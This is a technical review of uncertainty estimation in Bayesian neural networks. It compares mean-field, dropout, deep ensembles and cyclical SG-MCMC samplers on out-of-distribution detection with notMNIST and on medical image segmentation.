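The width of these Gaussians also depended on the prior variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues chose to give high confidence on held-out digits and high entropy on uniform noise images. They prove that under the linearised formula a larger prior variance never raises confidence, so it can be used to control confidence. Choosing the variance by the fit to digits alone, as is common, does not push the model towards uncertainty on other inputs.

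### What mean-field and dropout approximations lose

Mean-field approximations discard the correlations between weights, which often keep predictions uncertain where the data are uninformative. Take a linear model with two weights, a prior variance of 1 for each, and training inputs that all have x₁ = x₂. Suppose the data reduce the predictive variance for a unit-length input in that direction to 0.01. For a unit-length input with x₁ = −x₂, the data carry no information, so the exact variance is still 1. The best mean-field Gaussian gives both inputs a variance of about 0.02, which is twice the exact value for the first input but only a fiftieth of it for the second.

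Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike. The mean-field predictive variance is never above the exact one when averaged over inputs from all directions equally, and never below it when averaged over the training inputs. The exact posterior in these models is a single Gaussian, so the error comes entirely from the shape of the approximation, not from missed modes.

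In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, these approximations can't express some kinds of uncertainty, however they are optimised. Suppose two clusters of training data lie on opposite sides of the origin. At any point on the line between them that is nearer the origin than both ends, the output variance of a mean-field Gaussian can't exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it is at most 0.02 in the gap. Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units has a tighter limit, because the variance in the gap can't exceed the larger of the two end variances.

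The proof for dropout is short. Once the first layer is fixed, the output variance is

Σ_i Var(w_i) max(0, a_i(x))² + Var(b)

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i, w_i its output weight and b the output bias. Each term is convex in x, so the sum is convex and can't bulge upward between two points. Correlated output weights would add terms that could be negative, and those terms are what would allow a bulge.

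On a regression task with two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field inference and dropout with HMC and with exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the network, which is a Gaussian process. HMC and the Gaussian process gave nearly the same results, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as on the data.

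Depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, either approximation can match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. In practice, training didn't find such solutions, and in deeper networks the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small. When they started mean-field inference from weights that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, further optimisation removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible for this failure.

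The errors hurt performance in practice. In one experiment, each method picked 50 training examples, one at a time, from a 14-dimensional dataset about naval engines, always taking the example with the highest predicted variance. With one hidden layer, mean-field inference ended with a test error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 when the examples were picked at random. The Gaussian process improved from 0.12 to 0.04.

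These results concern low-dimensional regression, and not every comparison is so unfavourable. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that, in networks with one hidden layer, HMC beat mean-field approximations only on accuracy, and it questions the common belief that these approximations are generally too restrictive.

### Missing modes or missing variance

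A deep ensemble corrects much of the overconfidence in the gap between clusters of data. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) compares an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks with variational inference in a single basin, and finds that the ensemble is closer to the exact prediction, while the variational method is overconfident between clusters. That doesn't show that the missing modes caused the overconfidence, because the variational method also had too little variance within its basin. Foong and colleagues cite David MacKay's 1992 observation that a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix, which is still one Gaussian around one solution, recovers the rise in uncertainty away from the data. Too little variance, or variance in the wrong directions, is therefore enough to explain the overconfidence both between clusters and on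 inputs scaled far away from the data.

On EMNIST letters, the Kronecker-factored Gaussian removed about a third of the excess confidence if the target for every letter is 0.10, the uniform value, but it also made predictions on digits less confident. Missing modes explain the remaining excess only where another solution confidently predicts a different digit. In the two-class formula, widening the Gaussian around the first solution can't reproduce that disagreement. Whether real networks disagree this way has to be measured, and Fort and colleagues found that functions sampled around one solution make similar predictions.

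*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) separately varied the number of networks in an ensemble and the spread around each one. The researchers trained each model 30 times on image, text and molecular data, combined up to 20 of the networks, and compared plain ensembles with ones that had a SWAG or Laplace spread around every member. The spread clearly helped single networks on familiar data. Ranked from 1 (best) to 5 by the log probability given to test answers, SWAG averaged 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. With 20 members the order reversed, and the plain ensemble averaged 2.2 and SWAG 3.1. On unfamiliar data the added spread still helped slightly, but it often worsened predictions on familiar data. Variance within a mode therefore partly compensates for using a single network, but most of that benefit disappears once the average includes several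 separately trained networks.

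## notMNIST results as the number of networks grows

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for averaging separately trained networks by measuring predictive entropy on notMNIST letters as they increased M, the number of averaged predictions. They compared these ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which stays near one trained solution. As M grew, the ensembles' uncertainty about the letters rose much faster than dropout's. The experiment did not measure whether the networks lay in different modes, and later tests show that entropy on letters can rise for other reasons.

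### Ensembles against dropout

All the networks had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer during training. M is the number of trained networks in an ensemble. For dropout, it is the number of passes through one trained network, with a random 10% of the hidden units switched off in each pass. Histograms show the entropy for M = 1, 5 and 10 on the MNIST test digits and on letters.

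Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with M than dropout's. Dropout's entropy distribution kept a peak near zero, so it still assigned some letters to a digit with almost complete confidence. The earlier formulas predict this if the dropout passes give nearly the same probabilities.

The ensembles also had lower classification error, negative log-likelihood and Brier score on the digits than dropout did at the same M, and all three fell as the researchers added networks. The higher entropy on letters therefore didn't come with worse digit classification, as it does in many later methods.

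The choice of dropout rate may have made the gap look larger. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that dropout's only randomness comes from the on-off variable for each unit. The variance of that variable is π(1 − π), where π is the dropout rate, so it is 0.09 at a rate of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a rate of 0.5. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried 0.5 and rejected it because it performed worse, but a rate that performs better on digits may not give the highest entropy on letters.

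Adversarial training played a smaller part. For each training image x with label y, the researchers made a second image by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss ℓ:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

The step ε was 1% of the input range, and each network trained on both the original and the adversarial image. This encourages a network to give similar predictions in a small neighbourhood of each training image. With adversarial training, the entropy on letters rose slightly faster with M than in a plain ensemble. The plain ensemble, plotted separately, also beat dropout, so adversarial training can't account for the main result. Random shifts, tested as a control, helped less on digits than adversarial shifts did.

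The researchers also sorted the letters by how much the networks disagreed. Besides the letter I, the networks agreed on some versions of J, which also resemble a handwritten 1. The networks disagreed most on letters that look least like any digit, which fits the usual explanation.

The last test measured accuracy on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong and including only images whose top predicted probability exceeded a threshold. For example, if a model classifies 98.5% of digits correctly, its accuracy on 10,000 digits and 10,000 letters is 49% without a threshold. If a threshold of 0.9 keeps all the digits, accuracy rises to 90% when 1,000 letters also pass, but only to 66% when 5,000 do. In the actual experiment, dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, and the ensembles did much better. This measure is closer to practical use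 than entropy because it counts the errors that remain after a system sets aside its uncertain cases.

### Other images and other networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Dropout was again overconfident on the unseen classes, and the ensemble was less so. They also trained networks on only the dog photographs in ImageNet. Entropy on the other ImageNet photographs rose with the size of the ensemble, but this experiment did not include dropout.

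Louizos and Welling found that an ensemble did not beat dropout on notMNIST when they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, although it had done so with the fully connected network. They trained LeNet on MNIST and compared several methods on the notMNIST letters, using 10 networks in the ensemble and 100 samples for the other methods. An ordinary network had a median entropy of almost zero. Louizos and Welling suspect that ensembles are sensitive to settings such as the strength of adversarial training. They used ε = 0.25, while the original experiment used 1% of the input range. They also used a dropout rate of 0.5, which gives dropout more variance than the original rate of 0.1. Either change could have removed the ensemble's advantage.

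In Louizos and Welling's experiment, their own variational approximation did best on letters. It fits one set of mean weights, multiplies them by random factors and learns a flexible distribution for those factors. This distribution can have several peaks, but Louizos and Welling did not test whether it did. The method's error on digits was 0.7%, the same as the ensemble's, while dropout's was 0.5%. They ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, training on five classes and testing on the other five. The ensemble and dropout had about the same uncertainty on the unseen classes, but the ensemble made more errors on the classes used in training (21% against 16%).

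A modified ensemble in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) provides a stronger objection to the multi-mode explanation. In the limit of very wide networks, a standard ensemble does not correspond to any Bayesian posterior. The paper adds a random function to each network and keeps it fixed during training, so that in the same limit each trained network is a random draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process. When both ensembles have unlimited members, the variance of the modified ensemble's predictions is at least as high as that of the standard ensemble's.

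The test used networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. With ten networks and a confidence threshold of 0.6, the modified ensemble had over 15% lower error than the standard one on the mixture of digits and letters. Its error on digits was about 0.2% higher. The Gaussian process posterior, computed directly without training any networks, gave nearly the same entropies on letters as the larger modified ensembles.

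A Gaussian process posterior of this kind has only one mode, but it made less confident predictions on letters than a standard ensemble of separately trained networks. High entropy on letters therefore doesn't require several modes, as Young's linear model also showed. The result has limits because the Gaussian process describes very wide networks, and the size of its effect depends on a scale setting that trades performance on familiar data against performance on unfamiliar data. There was also no clear difference between the methods when they were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

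### A sampler with added noise

Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty*, reported one of the larger gains on notMNIST for a sampler meant to visit several modes. Their method trains a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way, and for each small batch it computes the gradient X_i of the loss on every image. It then adds up the inner products between different images' gradients:

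Σ_{i≠j} ⟨X_i, X_j⟩ = ‖Σ_i X_i‖² − Σ_i ‖X_i‖²

The sum is large while the network can still improve in a common direction, because the gradients point the same way. It is small when the gradients cancel, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the weights are near a mode. Whenever the sum falls below a threshold, the method saves the current weights as a sample, then adds Gaussian noise to the next training step so that the weights can leave that mode and find another.

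Park and colleagues averaged 60 samples and compared the result with 60 dropout passes and 60 samples from SGLD, which adds noise to every training step. The last column below is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely digits that would give the same entropy.

| Method | Accuracy on digits | Mean entropy on letters | Equivalent number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-uncertainty sampler | 98.05% | 1.355 | 3.9 |
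| Dropout | 99.39% | 0.665 | 1.9 |
| SGLD | 95.34% | 0.107 | 1.1 |

The new sampler had about twice dropout's entropy on notMNIST letters but made more than three times as many errors on MNIST digits (1.95% against 0.61%). SGLD is a weak baseline here. Its 4.7% error rate is high for a convolutional network on MNIST, so Park and colleagues may not have tuned it well. They did not include a deep ensemble in the comparison.

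The gain could come from a single mode. In SGLD, the step size fixes the amount of noise so that the samples follow the posterior in the long run. Park and colleagues' update has a separate noise level σ. A large σ would scatter the samples widely around a single solution, which would raise the entropy on letters and probably lower accuracy on digits. Their results show higher entropy and lower accuracy. They did not measure how far apart the samples were or how much the samples' predictions differed, so we can't tell whether the samples reached other modes or spread widely around one. A fairer test would add noise to one trained network until its digit accuracy also fell to 98.05%, then compare its entropy on letters with that of their method.

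Zhang and colleagues also found higher entropy on notMNIST with their cyclical sampler, which was designed to leave a mode at regular intervals.

### What entropy on letters leaves out

Mean entropy doesn't show how entropy varies between letters. A method with a mean of 1.355 might give every letter an entropy of 1.355, or it might give 59% of letters the maximum entropy of 2.30 and the other 41% an entropy of zero, confidently misclassifying them as digits. The histograms of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues would reveal the difference, as would the cumulative curves that Louizos and Welling plotted, which show the share of letters below each entropy value.

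The entropy on letters is also hard to interpret without the entropy on digits. For example, raising the softmax temperature T, the constant that divides all the logits, increases both. It doesn't change the weights or the predicted digits, so accuracy stays the same. For a letter with one logit that exceeds the other nine by 7, the entropy rises from 0.07 nats at T = 1 to 2.01 at T = 4, close to the maximum. For a digit whose top logit exceeds the others by 12, it rises from 0.001 to 1.30.

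This trick doesn't work on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, the letter has a higher entropy than the digit at both temperatures. If every image has one high logit and nine equal lower ones, changing the temperature never changes the order or the AUROC. With real logits the order can change somewhat, but a higher temperature can't make a poor detector look nearly perfect just by raising every score.

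Accuracy on digits is needed as well as AUROC, because a detector can separate the two datasets without being able to read digits. The constant program from the first section, which gives every digit a probability of 0.1, has an accuracy of only about 10% and an AUROC of 0.5, because all its scores are tied.

Adding up the brightness of the border pixels would separate many notMNIST letters from MNIST digits without a neural network. The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box within the 28-by-28 image, so the outermost pixels are nearly always black. Many notMNIST letters reach the edge of the image.

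The border pixels also make it easier for networks to disagree, because training can leave the weights attached to them at their random initial values. A Gaussian around a single solution could produce the same disagreement if it kept the prior's full variance for these weights. An ensemble could therefore score better on notMNIST because of differences in its starting weights that have little to do with different ways of reading digits.

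Researchers can reduce this problem by testing on several unfamiliar datasets, including ones in the same format as the training images. They can also report a second detection measure, FPR95, the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This measures false alarms at a setting that someone might actually use.

### Recent tests with AUROC and accuracy

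In tests on clothing and Japanese characters, *Epistemic Deep Learning* reports about the same AUROC for a deep ensemble as for its own method, a network that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. The ensemble had a lower AUPRC, which combines the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. AUPRC depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test, so its values are hard to compare between studies that use different proportions.

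Toure and Stephens show that mean uncertainty can be much higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones even when detection is poor. They trained a network with a Gaussian approximate posterior on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format, and tested it on Japanese characters. The table compares three scores computed from the same 50 weight samples. The ratio is the mean score on unfamiliar images divided by the mean score on familiar ones.

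| Score | AUROC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Highest averaged probability, sign reversed | 0.665 | 2.07 |
| Summed variance of the class probabilities | 0.710 | 5.92 |
| Disagreement | 0.724 | 5.92 |

The summed variance and the disagreement had the same ratio but different AUROCs. In a second task, on hospital records, the summed variance had the highest ratio (1.71, against 1.61 for disagreement) but a lower AUROC than disagreement (0.778 against 0.802). Toure and Stephens explain that the summed variance varied so much within each group that the two groups overlapped despite their different means. The same could be true of the mean entropies that Park and colleagues reported, since they gave no entropy for digits.

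The most detailed recent test on notMNIST uses small training sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained LeNet on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They compared an ordinary network with a mean-field variational one, using predictive entropy as the score for both, and averaged 500 samples from the variational network.

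| Training digits | Model | Accuracy on digits | AUROC on letters | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One network | 84.20% | 0.542 | 94.6% |
| 500 | Variational | 92.56% | 0.857 | 40.4% |
| 1,000 | One network | 88.26% | 0.662 | 89.1% |
| 1,000 | Variational | 95.22% | 0.906 | 30.9% |
| 5,000 | One network | 97.01% | 0.825 | 61.3% |
| 5,000 | Variational | 97.92% | 0.932 | 26.0% |

With 500 digits, the ordinary network was barely better than chance at telling letters from digits. Much of its disadvantage may come from being a worse classifier, since its accuracy was eight percentage points lower. The comparison at 5,000 digits is more informative because the accuracies are within one point of each other. The variational network still wrongly flagged only 26% of digits, compared with 61% for the ordinary network. It used a single Gaussian, so the gain didn't require several modes. Kristiadi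 and colleagues saw only small AUROC gains from Gaussians around one solution on EMNIST letters. The studies differ in training set, approximation and letters, so it isn't clear why the gains differed.

Changing the score helped the ordinary network as much as averaging did. Raina and Schmah also scored each image by the distance between its logits and those of its fifth-nearest training image. With 500 training digits, this raised the ordinary network's AUROC on notMNIST from 0.542 to 0.904, above the 0.857 that the variational network reached with entropy. A single network's logits therefore contained information about unfamiliarity that its softmax entropy did not capture. With 5,000 digits, however, the distance score reached 0.919, slightly below the variational network's 0.932, and on clothing images the variational network was ahead at every training size.

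In a second experiment, Raina and Schmah started from weights trained on ImageNet and used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The mean AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.905 for the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network and 0.912 for the variational network's predictive entropy, so averaging predictions added almost nothing. Disagreement alone reached only 0.687. They attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, which they kept narrow around the pretrained weights.

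## A sampler that moves between modes: cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC

Zhang and colleagues designed cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC (cSG-MCMC) to reach several modes in a single training run. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods take random steps that, in the long run, sample from a target distribution. cSG-MCMC raises its step size at regular intervals to leave one mode, then lowers it to sample the next. There is good evidence that it reaches different solutions, and its predictions on notMNIST letters had higher entropy than those of samplers without restarts. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the number of modes caused the higher entropy.

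### Why Langevin dynamics stays in one mode

In ordinary stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the step size α_k sets both how far the gradient moves the weights and how much noise they receive. SGLD follows the posterior in the long run if the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. A common choice is α_k = a(b + k)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1. A constant step would keep the sampler moving but leave a permanent error. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) bounds this error by a term that grows with the square root of the step size times the number of dimensions, which for a network is the number of weights.

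As the step size shrinks, leaving a mode gets harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an equally weighted mixture of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians in a five-by-five grid. Neighbouring peaks are 2 apart and each Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the density halfway between two neighbouring peaks is about 8.7 million times lower than at the peaks.

At step k, the plain Langevin sampler used a step size of about 0.05 k^(−0.55), and these sizes add up to roughly 14 over 50,000 steps. Noise alone would carry the sampler a typical distance of √(2 × 14), or about 5, along each axis, which is more than twice the spacing of the peaks. But the gradient keeps pulling the sampler back toward its current peak, so reaching another one would take an unlikely series of noise steps in the same direction. In the plotted results, a single chain (one run of the sampler) found one of the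 25 modes.

### One cycle, step by step

cSG-MCMC replaces the shrinking step with

α_k = (α₀/2) [cos(π · mod(k − 1, ⌈K/M⌉) / ⌈K/M⌉) + 1]

where K is the total number of steps, M the number of cycles and α₀ the initial step size. Each cycle has ⌈K/M⌉ steps, and the mod function gives the position within the cycle. The step falls from α₀ almost to zero, then jumps back to α₀.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in four cycles of 50. The initial step size was 0.5. In each cycle, the first 40 epochs (80%) were for exploration and the last 10 were for sampling.

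| Epochs into the cycle | Step size | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | Exploration |
| 20 | 0.327 | Exploration |
| 30 | 0.173 | Exploration |
| 40 | 0.048 | Sampling starts |
| 45 | 0.012 | Sampling |
| 49 | 0.0005 | Sampling |
| 50 | 0.500 | Next cycle starts |

During exploration, the weights follow the gradient without added noise:

θ ← θ − α ∇Ũ

This phase is ordinary training, and the sampler saves no weights during it because the steps are too large to follow the posterior accurately. A Metropolis test could in principle correct the error by rejecting inaccurate steps, but it takes a lot of computation and would reject many of the large ones.

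When the step size has fallen to about 0.048, the sampler starts adding Langevin noise. It saves three weight settings per cycle. The step size then returns to 0.5, about a thousand times its value in the cycle's last epoch, and the weights leave the region just sampled. The sampler averages the predictions of all 12 saved settings.

In the Gaussian mixture, large steps can carry the sampler out of a mode even without noise. Near a peak, the gradient of U is the distance from the peak divided by the variance, 0.03, so a step of size α multiplies that distance by 1 − α/0.03. The cyclical sampler started each cycle with a step size of 0.09, which makes the factor −2, so each step lands on the opposite side of the peak and twice as far away, until another peak is closer. Once the step size falls below 0.06, about 39% of the way through the cycle, the distance starts to shrink and the sampler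 settles into a mode. Large steps probably have a similar effect in narrow valleys of a network's loss.

In the neural network experiments, the sampling phase covered much less of each mode than the theory requires. Zhang and colleagues sampled from exp(−U/T) with a temperature T of about 0.0045, while the actual posterior has T = 1. This raises the posterior to roughly the power 222, which makes a Gaussian mode about 15 times narrower. They took this temperature from earlier work without tuning it. When they varied it, they got the best results at T = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and T = 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

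The sampler is also not exact in the long run. Zhang and colleagues bound the bias of its averages by a term proportional to 1/(α₀K) + α₀. The first part vanishes as the number of steps K grows, but the second remains because every cycle returns to the initial step size α₀. Their analysis leaves out the exploration phase.

### Checks that the sampler changes mode

Zhang and colleagues ran four chains of 50,000 steps on the mixture with each method, using 30 cycles per chain for the cyclical sampler. In the runs they plot, plain Langevin dynamics found 4 of the 25 modes and the cyclical sampler found all of them.

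The averages over ten runs in the appendix are less dramatic. A mode counts as covered if more than 100 samples fall within 0.25 of its centre. A single plain chain covered 1.8 modes on average, and a single cyclical chain covered 6.7. Parallel plain chains covered 18 on average, and parallel cyclical chains covered 24.4. Four plain chains covering 1.8 modes each would reach only about seven, so the parallel runs probably used more than four chains.

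The single-chain result also suggests that restarts are not independent draws. If each of the 30 cycles had ended in a mode picked at random, a chain would have visited about 18 of the 25 modes. The average was 6.7, which suggests that many restarts returned to modes the chain had already visited. Part of the cyclical sampler's advantage may also come from the weak baseline, since the plain sampler's step sizes add up to 14, compared with about 2,250 for the cyclical sampler.

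For networks, Zhang and colleagues compared the 12 weight settings saved on CIFAR-100 with 12 from a plain sampler. They drew a map in which the distances between points reflect the distances between weight settings. The cyclical samples formed four clusters and the plain samples one. They then moved in a straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles:

θ(λ) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1

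The test error rose to a spike along the way. Between samples from the plain sampler it changed smoothly.

Neither check rules out copies of one network with relabelled hidden units. Such copies would also form separate clusters, and the error can be high on part of the line between them. Matching up the hidden units first, as Ainsworth and colleagues did, can remove this high error, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

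Averaging the samples gives better evidence that they differ. A single cyclical sample had a higher test error than a single plain one, but the average of the cyclical samples had a clearly lower error. Averaging copies of one network cannot lower its error, so at least some of the samples computed different functions.

Failing to reach the copies may still be a warning sign. Statistical mixture models have a similar problem, because relabelling the J components gives J! copies of each mode and most samplers do not visit them all. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) argues that a sampler that cannot reach every mode has clearly not converged, although some statisticians consider missing some copies harmless and even convenient.

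Even a sampler that finds different modes may give them the wrong weights. In *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling*, a mode's weight depends on its width as well as its height, so if two modes are equally high but one is twice as wide in a single direction, the wider one gets twice the weight. Zhang and colleagues weight every cycle equally because the saved networks have similar likelihoods, but this comparison only covers the modes' heights.

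Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Cyclical MCMC Sampling*, show that cyclical samplers can get these weights badly wrong. They tested a sampler that flattens the distribution in the middle of each cycle and restores it by the end, using an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians centred at 5 and −5. When both Gaussians had a standard deviation of 1, the sampler gave the first a weight of 0.497 after 1,000 cycles. When the second had a standard deviation of 0.1, the first got 0.87 instead of 0.5, because the narrow mode is so small in the flattened distribution that the sampler almost never finds it. The shape around each mode was still about right. They prove that the method converges to the correct distribution if the sampler mixes quickly at every stage and the cycles are long enough.

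Weighting the modes incorrectly can change the predictive entropy on a letter. In the earlier example of two confident networks that predict different digits, the entropy is 0.94 nats when the networks have equal weights but 0.65 nats when their weights are 0.87 and 0.13.

### Test errors with and without restarts

Comparing cyclical sampling with snapshot ensembles, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, helps separate the effect of the restarts from that of the noise. Snapshot ensembles use the same cyclical step size but add no noise, and they save one set of weights at the end of each cycle. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 test errors, averaged over three runs. SGHMC is a version of Langevin sampling that gives the weights a velocity with friction. cSGLD and cSGHMC are the cyclical versions of Langevin sampling and SGHMC.

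| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.29% | 23.61% |
| SGLD | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| SGHMC | 4.93% | 22.60% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 4.46% | 20.83% |
| cSGLD | 4.29% | 20.55% |
| cSGHMC | 4.27% | 20.50% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restarts. The snapshot ensemble accounts for about 90% of cSGLD's gain over SGLD on CIFAR-100 and about 81% on CIFAR-10. The noise and the extra samples within each cycle add the rest. They might have added more at a higher temperature.

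The plain samplers were reasonable baselines. Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise early in training hurt these samplers, so they added it only in the last 50 of 200 epochs. They averaged 20 samples.

More cycles did not help when the total training time was fixed. cSGLD's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.27% with two cycles, 4.29% with four and 4.33% with five, probably because more cycles leave less time for each. Shortening the exploration phase from 80% to 70% of the cycle lowered the error further, to 4.08%.

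One cyclical run had a lower error on CIFAR-10 than four plain SGLD chains of 100 epochs each, which reached 5.11% with twice as much total training. Four plain chains of 200 epochs each reached 4.15%, slightly better than the cyclical run, but took four times as much training.

On ImageNet, with a larger network called ResNet-50 and three cycles, cSGHMC had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood than the snapshot ensemble (0.888 against 0.894). Their accuracy was almost the same, at 77.11% and 77.14%.

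### Entropy on notMNIST letters

To test uncertainty on unseen classes, Zhang and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST digits until it converged. They then plotted the cumulative distribution of predictive entropy on notMNIST letters for each method. A method that makes confident predictions on the letters assigns many of them low entropy, so its curve rises early.

The two cyclical samplers gave low entropy to the fewest letters. The snapshot ensemble had lower entropy than they did, and the plain samplers had higher entropy than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this order to restarts, which reach several modes, and noise, which covers the area around each. A snapshot ensemble has only restarts, a plain sampler has only noise, and cSG-MCMC has both.

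The explanation fits the curves, but the algorithms in the figure differ in more than the number of modes they explore. According to the appendix, the cyclical samplers and the snapshot ensemble all used four cycles. The plain samplers started with the same step sizes as their cyclical versions, but their schedule reduced the step size to about 1% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. The cyclical samplers therefore moved much further, which could raise the entropy even if they stayed within a single broad mode.

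A direct test would vary the number of cycles, keep the total number of samples fixed, and measure disagreement within and between cycles. If 12 samples from one cycle gave the same entropy as three from each of four cycles, the extra modes would not matter.

Four modes also limit how uncertain the averaged prediction can be. If the samples within a cycle predict nearly the same probabilities and give 0.95 to one digit, as in the earlier examples, the entropy on a letter is at most about 1.55 nats. It reaches this limit when the four modes predict four different digits, and the limit is well below the maximum of 2.30.

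### Replica exchange

Replica exchange runs two samplers at the same time instead of changing one sampler's step over time. One has a low temperature T₁ and samples a mode closely, while the other has a higher temperature T₂ and moves around more freely. They swap positions with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U(θ₁) − U(θ₂))])

If the hotter sampler has found weights with a lower U, the two always swap, and the colder one continues from the new region. With small batches of data, noise in the estimates of U makes swaps too frequent on average, because the exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Deng's *Non-Convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) develops versions that correct for this noise and tests them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with networks including ResNet-20. In one comparison, the two exchanging samplers ran for 500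 epochs each and a cyclical sampler ran for 1,000, so the total training was the same.

Deng also tests other samplers by training on MNIST digits 0 to 4 and using digits 5 to 9, instead of notMNIST, as the unseen classes. Both groups come from the same dataset, so a network can't separate them by the black borders that distinguish many MNIST digits from notMNIST letters.

### Medical image segmentation

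Segmentation networks assign a class to every point of an image, for example to mark the chambers of the heart in a scan. In *Efficient Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for nnU-Net*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, with restarts but no added noise. The cosine schedule made training unstable, so they raised the step size only for the first epoch of each cycle, to ten times its usual starting value. They trained for three cycles of 400 epochs and saved many sets of weights, called checkpoints, near the end of each cycle.

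They trained on one collection of heart scans, then tested on held-out scans from it and on two other collections, from Siemens and Philips scanners. These two contain the same heart structures, so they are shifted inputs. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Familiar scans | Siemens | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
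| One network | 2.56 | 4.34 | 3.79 |
| Dropout | 1.70 | 3.41 | 2.95 |
| Five separately trained networks | 1.63 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| 30 checkpoints from one cycle | 1.25 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| 10 checkpoints from each of three cycles | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2.61 |

The last two rows both average 30 checkpoints, so comparing them comes close to the test that is missing for notMNIST. Using three cycles instead of one lowered the error by only 0.08 percentage points on each shifted collection and did not lower it on familiar scans. More than 90% of the gain over a single network came from checkpoints around one solution. The extra cycles did help in one example with a small right ventricle, where only the three-cycle method and the separately trained networks flagged the failed region as uncertain.

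Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, are more positive about multiple modes. They compared cyclical SGHMC with dropout and with 20 separately trained networks on scans of the hippocampus, abdominal organs and kidneys. The shifts included added noise, rotation, blanked-out rectangles and a change from CT to MRI. For the cyclical sampler, they saved one set of weights from each of the last 20 cycles.

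They conclude that methods that capture several modes give more reliable uncertainty, but also report that their separately trained networks differed too little from one another and did not give reliable uncertainty across the shifts. Their result therefore supports the cyclical sampler more than multi-mode methods in general. Dropout was also at a disadvantage because they kept its rate at 0.05 on two of the three datasets to protect accuracy, which leaves little variation between passes.

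### Microcanonical samplers of 2025 and 2026

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) runs one cycle in each of several parallel chains instead of several cycles in one chain. Each chain starts from a separately trained network, so the starting points provide the different modes. The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. It runs for a fixed 60,000 steps, exploring more at first and then settling down, and the last 10,000 steps provide the samples.

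The method took as little as about a tenth of the computing time of an earlier ensemble based on a form of HMC. The networks were small, with 850 to 106,190 weights in the classification tests. The table gives the average log probability of the correct answer on test data, where higher is better.

| Task | Weights | One network | One chain | Separately trained networks | Several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
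| MNIST digits | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews | 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 |

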